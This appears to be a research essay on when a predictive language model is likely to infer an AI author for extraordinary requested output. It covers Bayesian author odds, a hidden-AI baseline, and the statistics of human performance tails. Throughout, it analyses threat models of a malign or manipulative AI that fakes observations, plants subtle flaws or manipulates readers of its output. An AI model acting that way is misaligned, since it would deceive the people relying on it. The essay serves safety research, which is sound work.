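# Where the boundary of plausibly human-achievable output lies for a predictive model

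## What a predictive model does with a request, and why the inferred author matters

A predictive model, or predictor, is a computer system trained to estimate what text or other data comes next, given what it has seen so far. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as predictors of text. People wrote most of the text these models are trained on, and what comes next in a document depends a good deal on who is writing it, so accurate prediction requires some estimate of the author. This estimate matters for safety when someone requests work of a very high standard. A proof, a program or a research paper can be so good, or can appear so quickly, that an AI system is a likelier source than any person, and an AI system capable of writing it might be hostile. The human boundary is the point past which the probability of an AI author is higher than the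 person making the request will tolerate. Locating it requires some knowledge of what people can do and of how a predictor infers a document's source.

### Predicting the next word

The training task is easy to state. The model receives the beginning of a text and must guess the next word. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, uses the unfinished sentence "This document is about Natural Language", which anyone who knows the field will complete with "Processing". Nobody has to label anything for this kind of training, because every word in a book or on a web page already comes with the words before it. Formally, the model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the earlier tokens:

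$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$$

To produce a longer text, the program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats.

Continuing a text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires some procedure for long multiplication. In another example, a story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. A sensible continuation must account for what Linda and David each want and know, and for what the story's unnamed author intends for them.

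A predictive model can learn to represent what type of author wrote a text without being told. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an imagined encyclopedia that has three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, with no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, then examined its internal state at the fifth token of articles it had not seen. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from that state with 98% accuracy. The state also affected the network's output, which was A-type text 89% of the time when Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles.

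So the network had learned to identify authors only because that helps it guess the next statement. This implicit estimate of who or what produced a text is author inference. Andreas acknowledges that real models infer authors less cleanly, since the internet is much messier than the encyclopedia. One sample he took from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, fits no coherent author, because its narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them when they were a child. But he also describes a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in it tracked whether the reviewer meant to praise or complain, matching the ratings (reduced to positive or negative) 92% of the time, and the researchers could flip the tone of the generated reviews by forcing that unit high or low.

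### A prompt as an observation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) extends the idea from the author to the whole world around the document. It compares training data to footage from a camera, where the camera is the entire process by which information about events in the world reaches the internet and developers collect and filter it. The predictor treats a prompt as more footage from this camera and predicts what the camera would show next. To do that, it needs to estimate the hidden circumstances that would have led to the prompt. Material used in this way is called a conditional. Prompts are the most familiar kind, but extra training on selected examples can also act as one.

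The inference can run backwards in time. If a newspaper reports tomorrow that somebody has dug up treasure in Toronto, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what the predictor already knows. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him may infer that he wanted to be near his family. A predictor with a lot of information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, may rule out that explanation and have to fall back on a stranger one, such as an earthquake.

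None of this requires the model to do a textbook probability calculation. Replying to a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a member of Hubinger's team described the backward inference as a way to think about how a predictor might work, and did not expect a predictor to implement it literally.

A user cannot make a claim true by writing it in the prompt. If the user writes "by a brilliant human mathematician" at the top of a page, the predictor observes only that the page carries those words, which may be false. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of input an observation conditional, and they note that even a web address or a date attached to a text is only another observation, which somebody could have faked.

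Their main illustration concerns the AI alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with a statement that there is unfortunately no single solution, followed by general remarks about defining goals and ethical considerations. A naive user might have expected an attempt at a solution, but this is quite a good prediction, because nobody had solved the problem and a document with that title would most likely discuss what a solution might involve.

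Then they put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in the field. This time the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution, and listed what its chapters would cover. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, and only the apparent source of the document had changed.

These two samples are limited evidence. The second text announces a solution without giving one, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether it was the model's best attempt or merely a prediction of a document that makes big claims. The trick also did not seem to work on an older version that had been trained only to predict text. Still, the samples illustrate that the quality a user gets depends partly on the author the prompt implies, which is why users are tempted to imply ever better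 authors.

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Developers train chat assistants further by rewarding the answers they prefer, and Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model still behaves like a predictor with a particular conditional built in. Marks and colleagues set out Anthropic's account of chat assistants, the *persona selection model*, and its public summary raises a similar doubt about future systems because the scale of this later training grew substantially during 2025.

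### When the likeliest author is an AI

For most of history, texts had human authors and a predictor could safely assume one, but this is no longer true. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write a short essay titled "The future of AI", and the essay ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. When they instead put the question of authorship at the top of the essay, the model gave the name Sophia. This example is suggestive at most because, as they acknowledge, the model's later training may have tilted it towards calling itself an AI. But the argument doesn't depend on the example. More AI text on the internet raises the prior probability that any given page came from a machine, and better AI systems raise it further for pages of unusual quality.

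An AI author is a problem only if it is malign, meaning a misaligned AI that would write to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Suppose a model is conditioned on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing one year from now. One explanation is that human researchers found it in a year, which is very improbable. Another, also improbable, is that a powerful deceptive AI came into existence and published something that looks like a solution so that people would read and use it. A good predictor has to weigh these explanations against each other, and the human one fares worse the more extraordinary the request is. The training data need not contain any documents by such an AI, because the model only has to represent the possibility that one exists and what it might try to do, as any human reader of science fiction can.

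A predictive model can be dangerous when it predicts what a malign superintelligence would write, even if it is no smarter than a person and so cannot match the superintelligence's output. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who is trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take that person's advice, even though they have only human abilities, and several hundred such people working together could be a serious threat. Similarly, a model with the skill of a competent programmer can write a competent program with a deliberate flaw in it, if the predicted author would include one.

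The reply seems right, but the size of the danger still depends on the model's skill. A clumsy imitation might be easy to spot, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an early model's poor impression of a deceptive AI could be a useful warning. However, people ask for a solution to an unsolved problem because they do not have one, so they are badly placed to recognise a subtly wrong answer. For planning purposes, Hubinger and colleagues make the most cautious assumption, that reading the predicted output of a malign superintelligence is always fatal.

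This means that using a predictor does not by itself make AI safer. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, predictions of that future are safe, but the world was going to be fine anyway. If they are likely to exist, the predictions are dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method helps only if users can steer it away from malign authors. Their basic proposal is to predict humans, preferably humans working in a world without powerful AIs. They judge, without testing it, that text by humans, even rare and unusual ones, would be fairly safe. Humans also lie and sabotage, but readers have long experience with human liars and none with superintelligent ones.

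### Median human and max human

Restricting a predictor to human authors reduces its usefulness less than one might expect. A system that only imitates the people in its training data would not be expected to exceed them, but a predictor can in principle describe what people would do in circumstances that have never arisen. For instance, a user might condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for the results one year later.

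Hubinger and colleagues mark two levels of ability. The median human level is what an ordinary person could do, and without special care they would expect safety to break down as soon as a request goes beyond it. The max human level is the most that any conceivable person or group could do, or more concretely, any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Choosing conditionals carefully is supposed to raise the safe limit from median human towards max human. They see no hope for the method beyond max human, because a request for something no human society could produce all but guarantees that the model will predict an AI.

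They also advise against asking for more than the model can produce, because doing so makes an AI author more probable without improving the output. They would try increasingly demanding conditionals and stop when the results stop improving.

The definition does not specify the group's size or what makes conditions perfect, and five years is only an illustration. Still, the standard is generous, and the hope in the paper is that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will have useful abilities below it, which people could then use to align the next generation.

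### Two different questions about a request

Max human concerns whether any human could have written a given text. Its limit is the human ceiling, the best that any person or group could produce under good conditions, whether or not they are likely to have done so. A predictor instead has to estimate whether a human is the likely explanation for a document that has turned up with a particular date and name on it. That estimate determines the human boundary, so a text well below the ceiling can still fall outside the boundary.

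*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses two thresholds without always distinguishing them. In one place, the danger begins when a request goes beyond what humans are likely to do by default. In another, the limit is what any conceivable human society could achieve. Much valuable work lies between the two, and that may well include a full solution to the alignment problem. Perhaps a well-funded group could find one in five years, which would put it within human reach. But if the model is conditioned on a solution having appeared this morning, that possibility does very little to make a human author probable.

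Their chess example separates the two questions. In 1990, the natural explanation for an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptionally strong human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The ceiling on human ability had not dropped, but the boundary of plausibly human play had, because computers had become a much more common source than people of games that a world champion could play.

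The boundary therefore usually lies below the ceiling. How far below depends on the relative probabilities of the rival explanations and on what the person asking plans to do with the output. Someone who will run the resulting code on a hospital's computers should tolerate a much smaller chance of a malign author than someone who wants a sonnet.

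## The boundary as a comparison of probabilities

The probability that an AI wrote a given document depends on how common AI authors are in that setting and on how much more likely an AI is than a person to write such a document. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, combines the two.

### The author odds

Let $D$ be the document, or whatever the user has told the predictor about it. Let $C$ be the context, such as the date, the website and the name at the top. $A$ is the hypothesis that an AI wrote the document and $H$ the hypothesis that a human did. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each:

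$$P(A \mid D, C) = \frac{P(D \mid A, C)\,P(A \mid C)}{P(D \mid C)} \qquad P(H \mid D, C) = \frac{P(D \mid H, C)\,P(H \mid C)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

The term $P(D \mid C)$ is the awkward one, because computing it means adding up every way the document could have come about. It is the same in both formulas, so dividing the first by the second removes it and leaves the author odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D, C)}{P(H \mid D, C)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(H \mid C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A, C)}{P(D \mid H, C)}$$

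The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds of an AI author in this context before anyone looks at the document. They are practically zero for a letter dated 1950 and much higher for a product description from 2026. The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the document is under each hypothesis.

The comparison depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it works even though any particular document is very improbable for every author. Suppose a page has a thousand words and a perfect model of its human author gives each word a probability of one in ten on average. The page then has a probability of about 1 in $10^{1000}$. Its probability from an AI is also tiny, because the AI could have written an enormous number of other pages. If that probability is 1 in $10^{998}$, the AI was 100 times as likely as the human to produce this page, and the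 page is evidence for AI authorship by that factor.

The ratio also compounds with each word. If each of the page's 1,000 words is just 1% more probable from an AI than from a human, the ratio for the whole page is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. So a text can be strong evidence of an AI even if a person could have written every sentence in it.

A user requesting a text doesn't have it yet, so they supply a title, a date and perhaps some praise from reviewers. $D$ is then the much broader observation that some document fitting that description has appeared. Its probability under the human hypothesis is the chance that people would have produced such a document in that context. This can be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, which is easier to reason about than the probability of a string.

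### A worked example

Take a malign AI as the rival to the usual human author, and suppose the predictor starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that such an AI is behind whatever appears. Suppose also that this AI would certainly produce the requested output. If people would produce it 1 time in 100, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1/100} = \frac{1}{100}$$

If people would produce it only 1 time in 10,000, the same calculation gives even odds. The starting figure is invented, but the table shows how quickly the answer changes as the request becomes harder for people.

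| Chance that people produce the output | Odds of a malign AI against a human | Probability of a malign AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The human boundary is a line across this table, and its position depends on the user's tolerance. Rearranging the formula shows that the least probable output a user should request has a human probability equal to the prior odds divided by the highest odds the user will accept. A user who accepts odds of 1 to 100 can request things people would do as rarely as 1 time in 100, while one who accepts only 1 to 1,000 is limited to things people would do at least 1 time in 10.

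The calculation is exact, but its result is only as accurate as the estimate of the prior odds. Both users would be far too cautious if the true prior odds were 1 to a million, and far too bold if they were 1 to 100.

### The hidden-AI baseline

An obvious way to lower the prior odds is to describe a world in which nobody builds a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a collapse in AI investment or a catastrophic solar flare. They also consider a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. These events can be undesirable, as long as the predictor assigns them a reasonably high probability and they would hinder AI progress.

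Such conditions can reduce the chance that a malign AI arises later, but they don't help against one that already exists in secret, because it could fake the news of the solar flare along with everything else. The hidden-AI baseline is the probability the predictor assigns, before any request, to such an AI already existing. Uncertainty about what is happening inside other AI companies alone could make this baseline quite high.

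The baseline sets a floor on how improbable a request may be. Call the baseline $b$, and let $q$ be the probability that the requested observations come about without any such AI. If a hidden AI would arrange the observations with certainty, the two explanations have these weights:

$$\text{hidden AI: } b \times 1 \qquad\qquad \text{no hidden AI: } (1-b) \times q$$

When $b$ is small, $1-b$ is nearly 1, so the hidden AI becomes the likelier explanation roughly when $q$ falls below $b$. Adding detail to the prompt lowers $q$ but doesn't change $b$, so a condition meant to make the scenario safer can make it more dangerous. For example, if the probability of a nuclear war is 1 in 100 and the probability of the research given the war is 1 in 1,000, the probability of both is 1 in 100,000, which is below a baseline $b$ of 1 in 10,000.

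The same thing happens when a user feeds the output of one run into the next. Suppose each of three stages of a research project has a 1 in 100 chance of arising naturally. Chained together, they have a probability of 1 in a million. If the baseline probability of a hidden AI is 1 in 10,000, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to split the problem into parts and run them separately, so that each request stays more probable than the baseline. Three separate runs, each with odds of 1 to 100, carry a total risk of about 3%.

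Separate runs also have a limit. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of producing a malign author, a user can expect to encounter one after about $1/p$ runs, or about a hundred here. But the runs may not be independent. If the predictor has already determined whether malign AIs exist, every run will produce the same kind of author, and a hundred runs will be no more dangerous than one.

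The floor might soften if a predictor, asked for remarkably good research dated today, infers that the whole field is further along than it really is, which would make such research less remarkable. Hubinger and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and think it could limit how strange the predictions become. The inference raises $q$, because the human explanation now includes every history in which people had a head start. How much it raises $q$ depends on how probable those histories are.

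### When to leave a request unmade

Whether a 50% chance that the author is malign is acceptable depends on what would happen if nobody made the request. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) turns this into a rule against conditioning on any event whose probability is less than the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other strategy succeeds.

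Lucassen and Hubinger consider a race to solve the alignment problem before somebody builds a dangerous AI. The predictor describes a world, and people copy any useful research in it. A manipulative AI in that world would want to influence worlds where it does not exist, including the one where people are reading the output. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI knows what these readers will ask for, can make events in its world match the request, and wins outright if they read what it wrote.

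Let $O(M)$ be the model's prior odds that a manipulative AI exists, and let $p$ be the probability that the condition comes about naturally. The AI brings the condition about with probability 1, so the observation multiplies the odds by $1/p$:

$$O(M \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{O(M)}{p}$$

Suppose, generously, that every run without a manipulative AI succeeds. Since every run with one fails, $O(M)/p$ is also the odds of failure against success.

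The other strategy succeeds with probability $s$. Its odds of success are $O(S) = s/(1-s)$, and its odds of failure are the same fraction turned upside down, $1/O(S)$. The request is the worse choice when its odds of failure are higher:

$$\frac{O(M)}{p} > \frac{1}{O(S)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < O(M) \times O(S)$$

This is the rule. (The explanation in the post speaks of comparing the risk with the odds of success at one point, but the inequality only comes out if the comparison is with the odds of failure.)

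With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and an alternative that works half the time, the odds of success are 1 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the same as the floor set by the baseline. If the alternative works 90% of the time, its odds of success are 9 and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,100, so people with a good alternative should be more selective about what they ask a predictor. If the alternative works only 10% of the time, the limit drops to 1 in 90,000. At that limit, there is a 90% chance that the author is manipulative, and the request breaks even only because the alternative also fails 90% of the time.

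Suppose the alternative is to carry out in reality the plan that the prompt describes. Then $p$ and $s$ are the same number, and the inequality reduces to $s > 1 - O(M)$. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, simulating the plan beats attempting it unless the real attempt has a more than 99.99% chance of working. Lucassen and Hubinger thought in 2022 that people were probably in the region where simulating is better. The advantage disappears once the model's probability of a manipulative AI reaches 50%.

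I would be wrong to read this as permission, and they do not offer it as such.

They expect that nobody will need to go near the limit, and that using it would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. The limit is lenient because it assumes that every human-written solution works, although people can publish mistaken solutions without AI help. It also covers only an AI that exists at the start. A prompt that asks for 1,000 years of further history leaves plenty of time for someone in that history to build one, whereas ten years might be fine.

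### Can a user make the request hard to guess?

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, objected in the comments that the argument depends heavily on the AI knowing what people will ask for. If it has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability $g$, observing the request multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by $g/p$ rather than $1/p$. That factor could easily be less than 1, which would make the request evidence against a manipulative AI.

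Jermyn also proposed a way to keep $g$ low. The user could draw up ten equally good strategies and pick one at random, so that the AI would have at most a 1 in 10 chance of guessing which one. There might even be 1,000 weather patterns that would each push the simulated world's politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied with a small numerical example. If a helpful event happens naturally 1 time in 4, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 4. But if one of four such events is chosen at random, the AI matches the choice 1 time in 4, and a match also happens naturally 1 time in 4, so the odds do not change.

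The user gains nothing by asking, because the four events have to be mutually exclusive. (If they could happen together, the AI could arrange all of them and satisfy any choice.) Four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened even in a simulation with no condition.

So let each event have a probability of 1/8. A random choice among the four now multiplies the odds by $(1/4)/(1/8) = 2$. The user could get the same factor without randomising, by conditioning on the weaker statement "one of these four events happens", which has a natural probability of 1/2. The two methods are also equivalent for any number $k$ of exclusive, equally useful events with probability $q$ each, since both multiply the odds by $1/(kq)$.

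Jermyn accepted this and concluded that a user should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen was more hesitant about his own argument and wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the strategy, in case it offered a benefit without a tradeoff in a more complicated situation.

The reply shows that randomising doesn't help, but Jermyn's point about the assumption still holds. Hubinger and colleagues accept that if the AI matches the condition with a probability below 1, the floor falls in proportion. They also grant that not every malign AI would care about fooling the people who run a predictor. If only 1 in 100 would both bother and guess correctly, the point of even odds in the worked example moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. This reduction is probably smaller for the most important requests, because an AI can easily predict that people will ask for a solution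 to the alignment problem.

### How the boundary moves while people stay the same

Nothing in the formula requires human ability to change for the author odds to rise. The chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which an exceptionally strong game pointed to people in 1990 and to a computer in 2022, is easy to restate with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 human game in 1,000 reaches the required standard in both years. In 1990 there is one computer game on record for every 100 human games, and only 1 computer game in 100,000 is that strong:

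$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

By 2022 there are as many computer games as human ones, and 9 in 10 of them reach the standard:

$$1 \times \frac{9/10}{1/1{,}000} = 900$$

The odds that a computer is playing have risen from 1:10,000 to 900:1, even though the human players' skill has not changed.

Research mathematics went through a similar change in 2026, in months rather than decades. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's unreleased models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI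 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

These figures allow a very rough estimate. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems. If people have failed to solve a problem for fifty years, they might have about a 1 in 50 chance of solving it in the next year. For a problem that both are working on, that gives a likelihood ratio between 4 and 5 in favour of the AI. A year or two earlier, the ratio would have been close to zero because no AI system could do this kind of work.

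The 9% may be too high, since some of the results could be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. Even if half of the results were wrong, the ratio would still be above 2.

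Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has assembled a benchmark of 68 problems of the kind Paul Erdős left unsolved, all stated in Lean. Earlier benchmarks measured how close a machine could come to known human answers, but a correct solution to an open problem has no human answer to match. A predictor trained on many such solutions attributed to AI systems will learn to expect that the next one also came from an AI.

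People may be capable of producing an output even when they are unlikely to produce it. In October OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was within human ability for thirty years, but the probability of a human author has to reflect that there was only one Balaban.

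The odds can also differ between two documents that prove the same theorem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Hours later, Understanding AI reports, another mathematician announced a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts are still working through that draft. A predictor that learns only that someone proved the hypothesis that month has to consider both kinds of author, but seeing 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written, lets it rule out a human working alone.

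In all these cases the AI author is an ordinary system that a company ran on purpose, which complicates the link between an AI author and a malign one. In the earlier example of a request that people would satisfy 1 time in 10,000, a human and a malign AI were equally likely to be the source. Now suppose the source could also be one of many harmless AI systems, which together are 98 times as likely as the human. A malign AI is still as likely as a human, but its probability drops from 50% to 1% because the harmless systems account for 98%.

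The spread of capable AI could make an extraordinary document less alarming, provided the predictor believes most such systems are harmless. Hubinger and colleagues see no guarantee of that, because a predictor may correctly conclude that a model much like itself wrote the research and still not expect the most likely such model to be aligned. A user could try to condition on a world where developers build AI safely, but would first need a good idea of what a safe method is.

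The other option is to move the date back. A model trained only on data from before a certain year starts with the hidden-AI baseline of that year, when a secret superintelligence was less plausible. Hubinger and colleagues consider using such a model to predict events only up to the present. This approach gives up all the training data from later years. Training on everything and then asking about the past is not a substitute, because data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt describes one, the model may continue as if it had happened, or it may treat the prompt as fiction or as a record that a deceptive AI has tampered with.

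## How far the best individuals reach

To estimate the author odds, a predictor has to estimate how often people produce work as good as the document. This depends on the few people who could have written it, not on the average person. Hardly anyone can write a research paper in number theory, but number theorists publish them all the time, so such a paper is no sign of a machine. How good the best people are depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the number of people who can meet a standard falls as the standard rises.

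### Bell curves and heavier tails

On a bell curve, or normal distribution, the number of people falls very quickly with distance from the average. Only about 1 person in 740 is more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and the best of eight billion people is about 6.3 above it. If skill at some task follows this curve, with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 15, the best person alive would score about 195, less than twice the average. The best of eight million people would score about 177, so a population a thousand times larger raises the top score by only about 18 points.

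Heavy-tailed distributions thin out more slowly. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, describes a 1926 study in which Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry publications. He found that the number of authors with $N$ papers falls roughly as $1/N^2$. Doubling $N$ therefore roughly halves the number of authors with at least $N$ papers, and in a population a thousand times larger, the most prolific author should have about a thousand times as many papers. The rule must break down at some point, because for eight billion people it would predict someone with billions of papers.

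The same chapter contrasts research with sprinting. Usain Bolt won the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics in 9.81 seconds, 1% faster than the third-place runner's 9.91. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers, about two a month for 60 years, while a typical scientist of his century published about two a year. Among more than 15 million scientists active between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1% published something every year. That group produced 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

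### Shockley's hurdles

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, noticed this spread in the publication records of American national laboratories and proposed an explanation in 1957. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, persist until the paper is submitted, and make the changes the journal wants. Failing at any one of them means no paper. If $p_i$ is the chance of clearing hurdle $i$, the researcher's output $N$ is proportional to the product:

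$$N \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8$$

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague on every factor therefore produces $1.5^8$, or more than 25 times, as much. If output depended on the average of the factors instead, the advantage would be only 50%.

The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. It treats output as a product of factors, so the logarithm of output is the sum of their logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output itself is therefore roughly lognormal, with a long upper tail. The factors probably aren't independent, since people who are good at finding problems are likely to be good at recognising results too, but that would only make the tail longer.

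The formula limits how much skill can raise output, because no probability can exceed 1. A researcher who clears each hurdle half the time completes 1 attempt in 256, while a perfect researcher completes every attempt. Skill alone can therefore multiply the first researcher's output by at most 256, and any larger increase requires more attempts.

An extraordinary output does not require any single extraordinary ability. *Productivity of a Scientist* suggests that even Erdős may have been less superhuman than people think. Someone who checks a document one skill at a time, asking whether a human could be 25 times better at any of them, will put the boundary of human-achievable output too low.

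### What the counts show

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) fitted both a bell curve and a Pareto distribution (a power law, like Lotka's) to each of 198 samples, which together covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The Pareto distribution fit better in 186 of the samples.

O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of their fields between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, which had 25,006 authors, a bell curve would put about 35 people more than three standard deviations above the mean, at 10 articles or more, but 460 reached that level. A bell curve would also put 5 musicians above 10 Grammy nominations, but there were 64. The pattern held least often among politicians, in 31 of 42 samples. O'Boyle and Aguinis suspect this is because an election records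 only a win or a loss, so a landslide counts the same as a narrow victory.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, objected that the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance may have produced the extreme skew. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about the shape of performance, such as covering the full range of performers and comparing similar jobs. The agriculture sample seems not to cover the full range, because it contains only people who had already published in a leading journal. The right-hand edge of a bell curve, seen on its own, also looks like a steep one-sided slope. In the paper's data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, the bell curve fitted better when the measures came closer to meeting the conditions.

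Comparing only two distributions also cannot show that the better-fitting one is right. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples with about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, a distribution with an exponential tail fit best. Such a tail is heavier than a bell curve's but much thinner than a pure power law's. They attribute this to some people steadily accumulating results faster than others, without the sudden enormous jumps that would produce a power law. Aguinis worked on both papers, so this partly corrects his own earlier conclusion.

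The bell curve therefore looks wrong for published output, and the pure power law probably overstates how far the best people reach. But these studies mostly count works or wins, while someone using a predictor usually wants one superb document. *Productivity of a Scientist* warns that the number of papers is the least predictive of the many measures of scientific excellence; some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred papers.

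### Estimating a limit from past records

Extreme-value statistics, which studies the largest and smallest values in a data set, offers a more direct way to estimate a human ceiling. John Einmahl and Jan Magnus used it in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* to estimate the ultimate world record in 28 athletics events, "given today's state of the art". Einmahl and He (2025) returned to the 100 metres in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, using 25,244 times from 5,618 men.

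The method ignores most runners and looks at how the speeds bunch together near the top. Einmahl and He rank the times from fastest to slowest and use roughly the top 5% to fit a curve. For men it is approximately

$$\text{speed} \approx \text{limit} - c \times \text{rank}^{0.20}$$

where $c$ is a constant estimated from the data. The exponent means that the 32nd fastest speed on the fitted curve is twice as far from the limit as the fastest, because $32^{0.20} = 2$. Setting the rank to zero gives the limit, which comes out at 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. When they vary the share of times used between 3% and 7%, the median estimate is 9.56 seconds, just below Bolt's world record of 9.58. Their 95% confidence bound is 9.49.

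The women's data provide a good test because they start in 1991 and so leave out Florence Griffith Joyner's 1988 record of 10.49 seconds. The fastest time in them is 10.54, but the estimated limit is 10.34, so somebody who had never heard of Griffith Joyner could have concluded from other women's times that her record was humanly possible. A predictor has to make a very similar judgment about a remarkable document.

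Even in sprinting, the estimated limit is sensitive to the data. Einmahl and Magnus had used one personal best from each of 970 men, the fastest being 9.78 seconds, and estimated a limit of 9.29 seconds, which Tilburg University reported in *The 100 metres can be run in 9.29*. The two estimates are 0.27 seconds apart, more than the 0.20 seconds by which Bolt later beat the 9.78.

A limit estimated from records also applies only to the conditions in which people set them. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) proposes a model for the chance of a sub-two-hour marathon in a given year, and the model has to allow for the advantage of new shoes. Mathematicians get a similar advantage from the theorems, computers and techniques that earlier people left behind, and these keep improving.

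The method has a deeper problem with intellectual work, because it can find a limit only if the tail of the distribution has one. This depends on a number called the extreme-value index, which is negative when there is a finite limit. Einmahl and He estimate it at −0.20 for male sprinters. The index is zero for exponential and lognormal tails and positive for power laws, and none of these has a limit. Applied to counts of papers, the method would therefore give an infinite human ceiling, which is impossible because people need sleep and have finite lives. The true ceiling lies so far beyond most of the data that we can infer little about where it is.

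Proofs and novels also have no objective measure like a race time. Einmahl and He can treat a sprinter's times as repeated draws from one distribution, but mathematicians don't prove the same theorem again and again. Any estimate of the best possible proof therefore rests on judgement, and a precise figure would deserve little trust.

### From the ceiling to a likely author

Even if a few people could write the requested document, the author odds still depend on how likely it is that one of them did. Suppose 100,000 people each post one paper on a website in a year, and only 100 of them could prove a certain theorem. An author picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of those 100.

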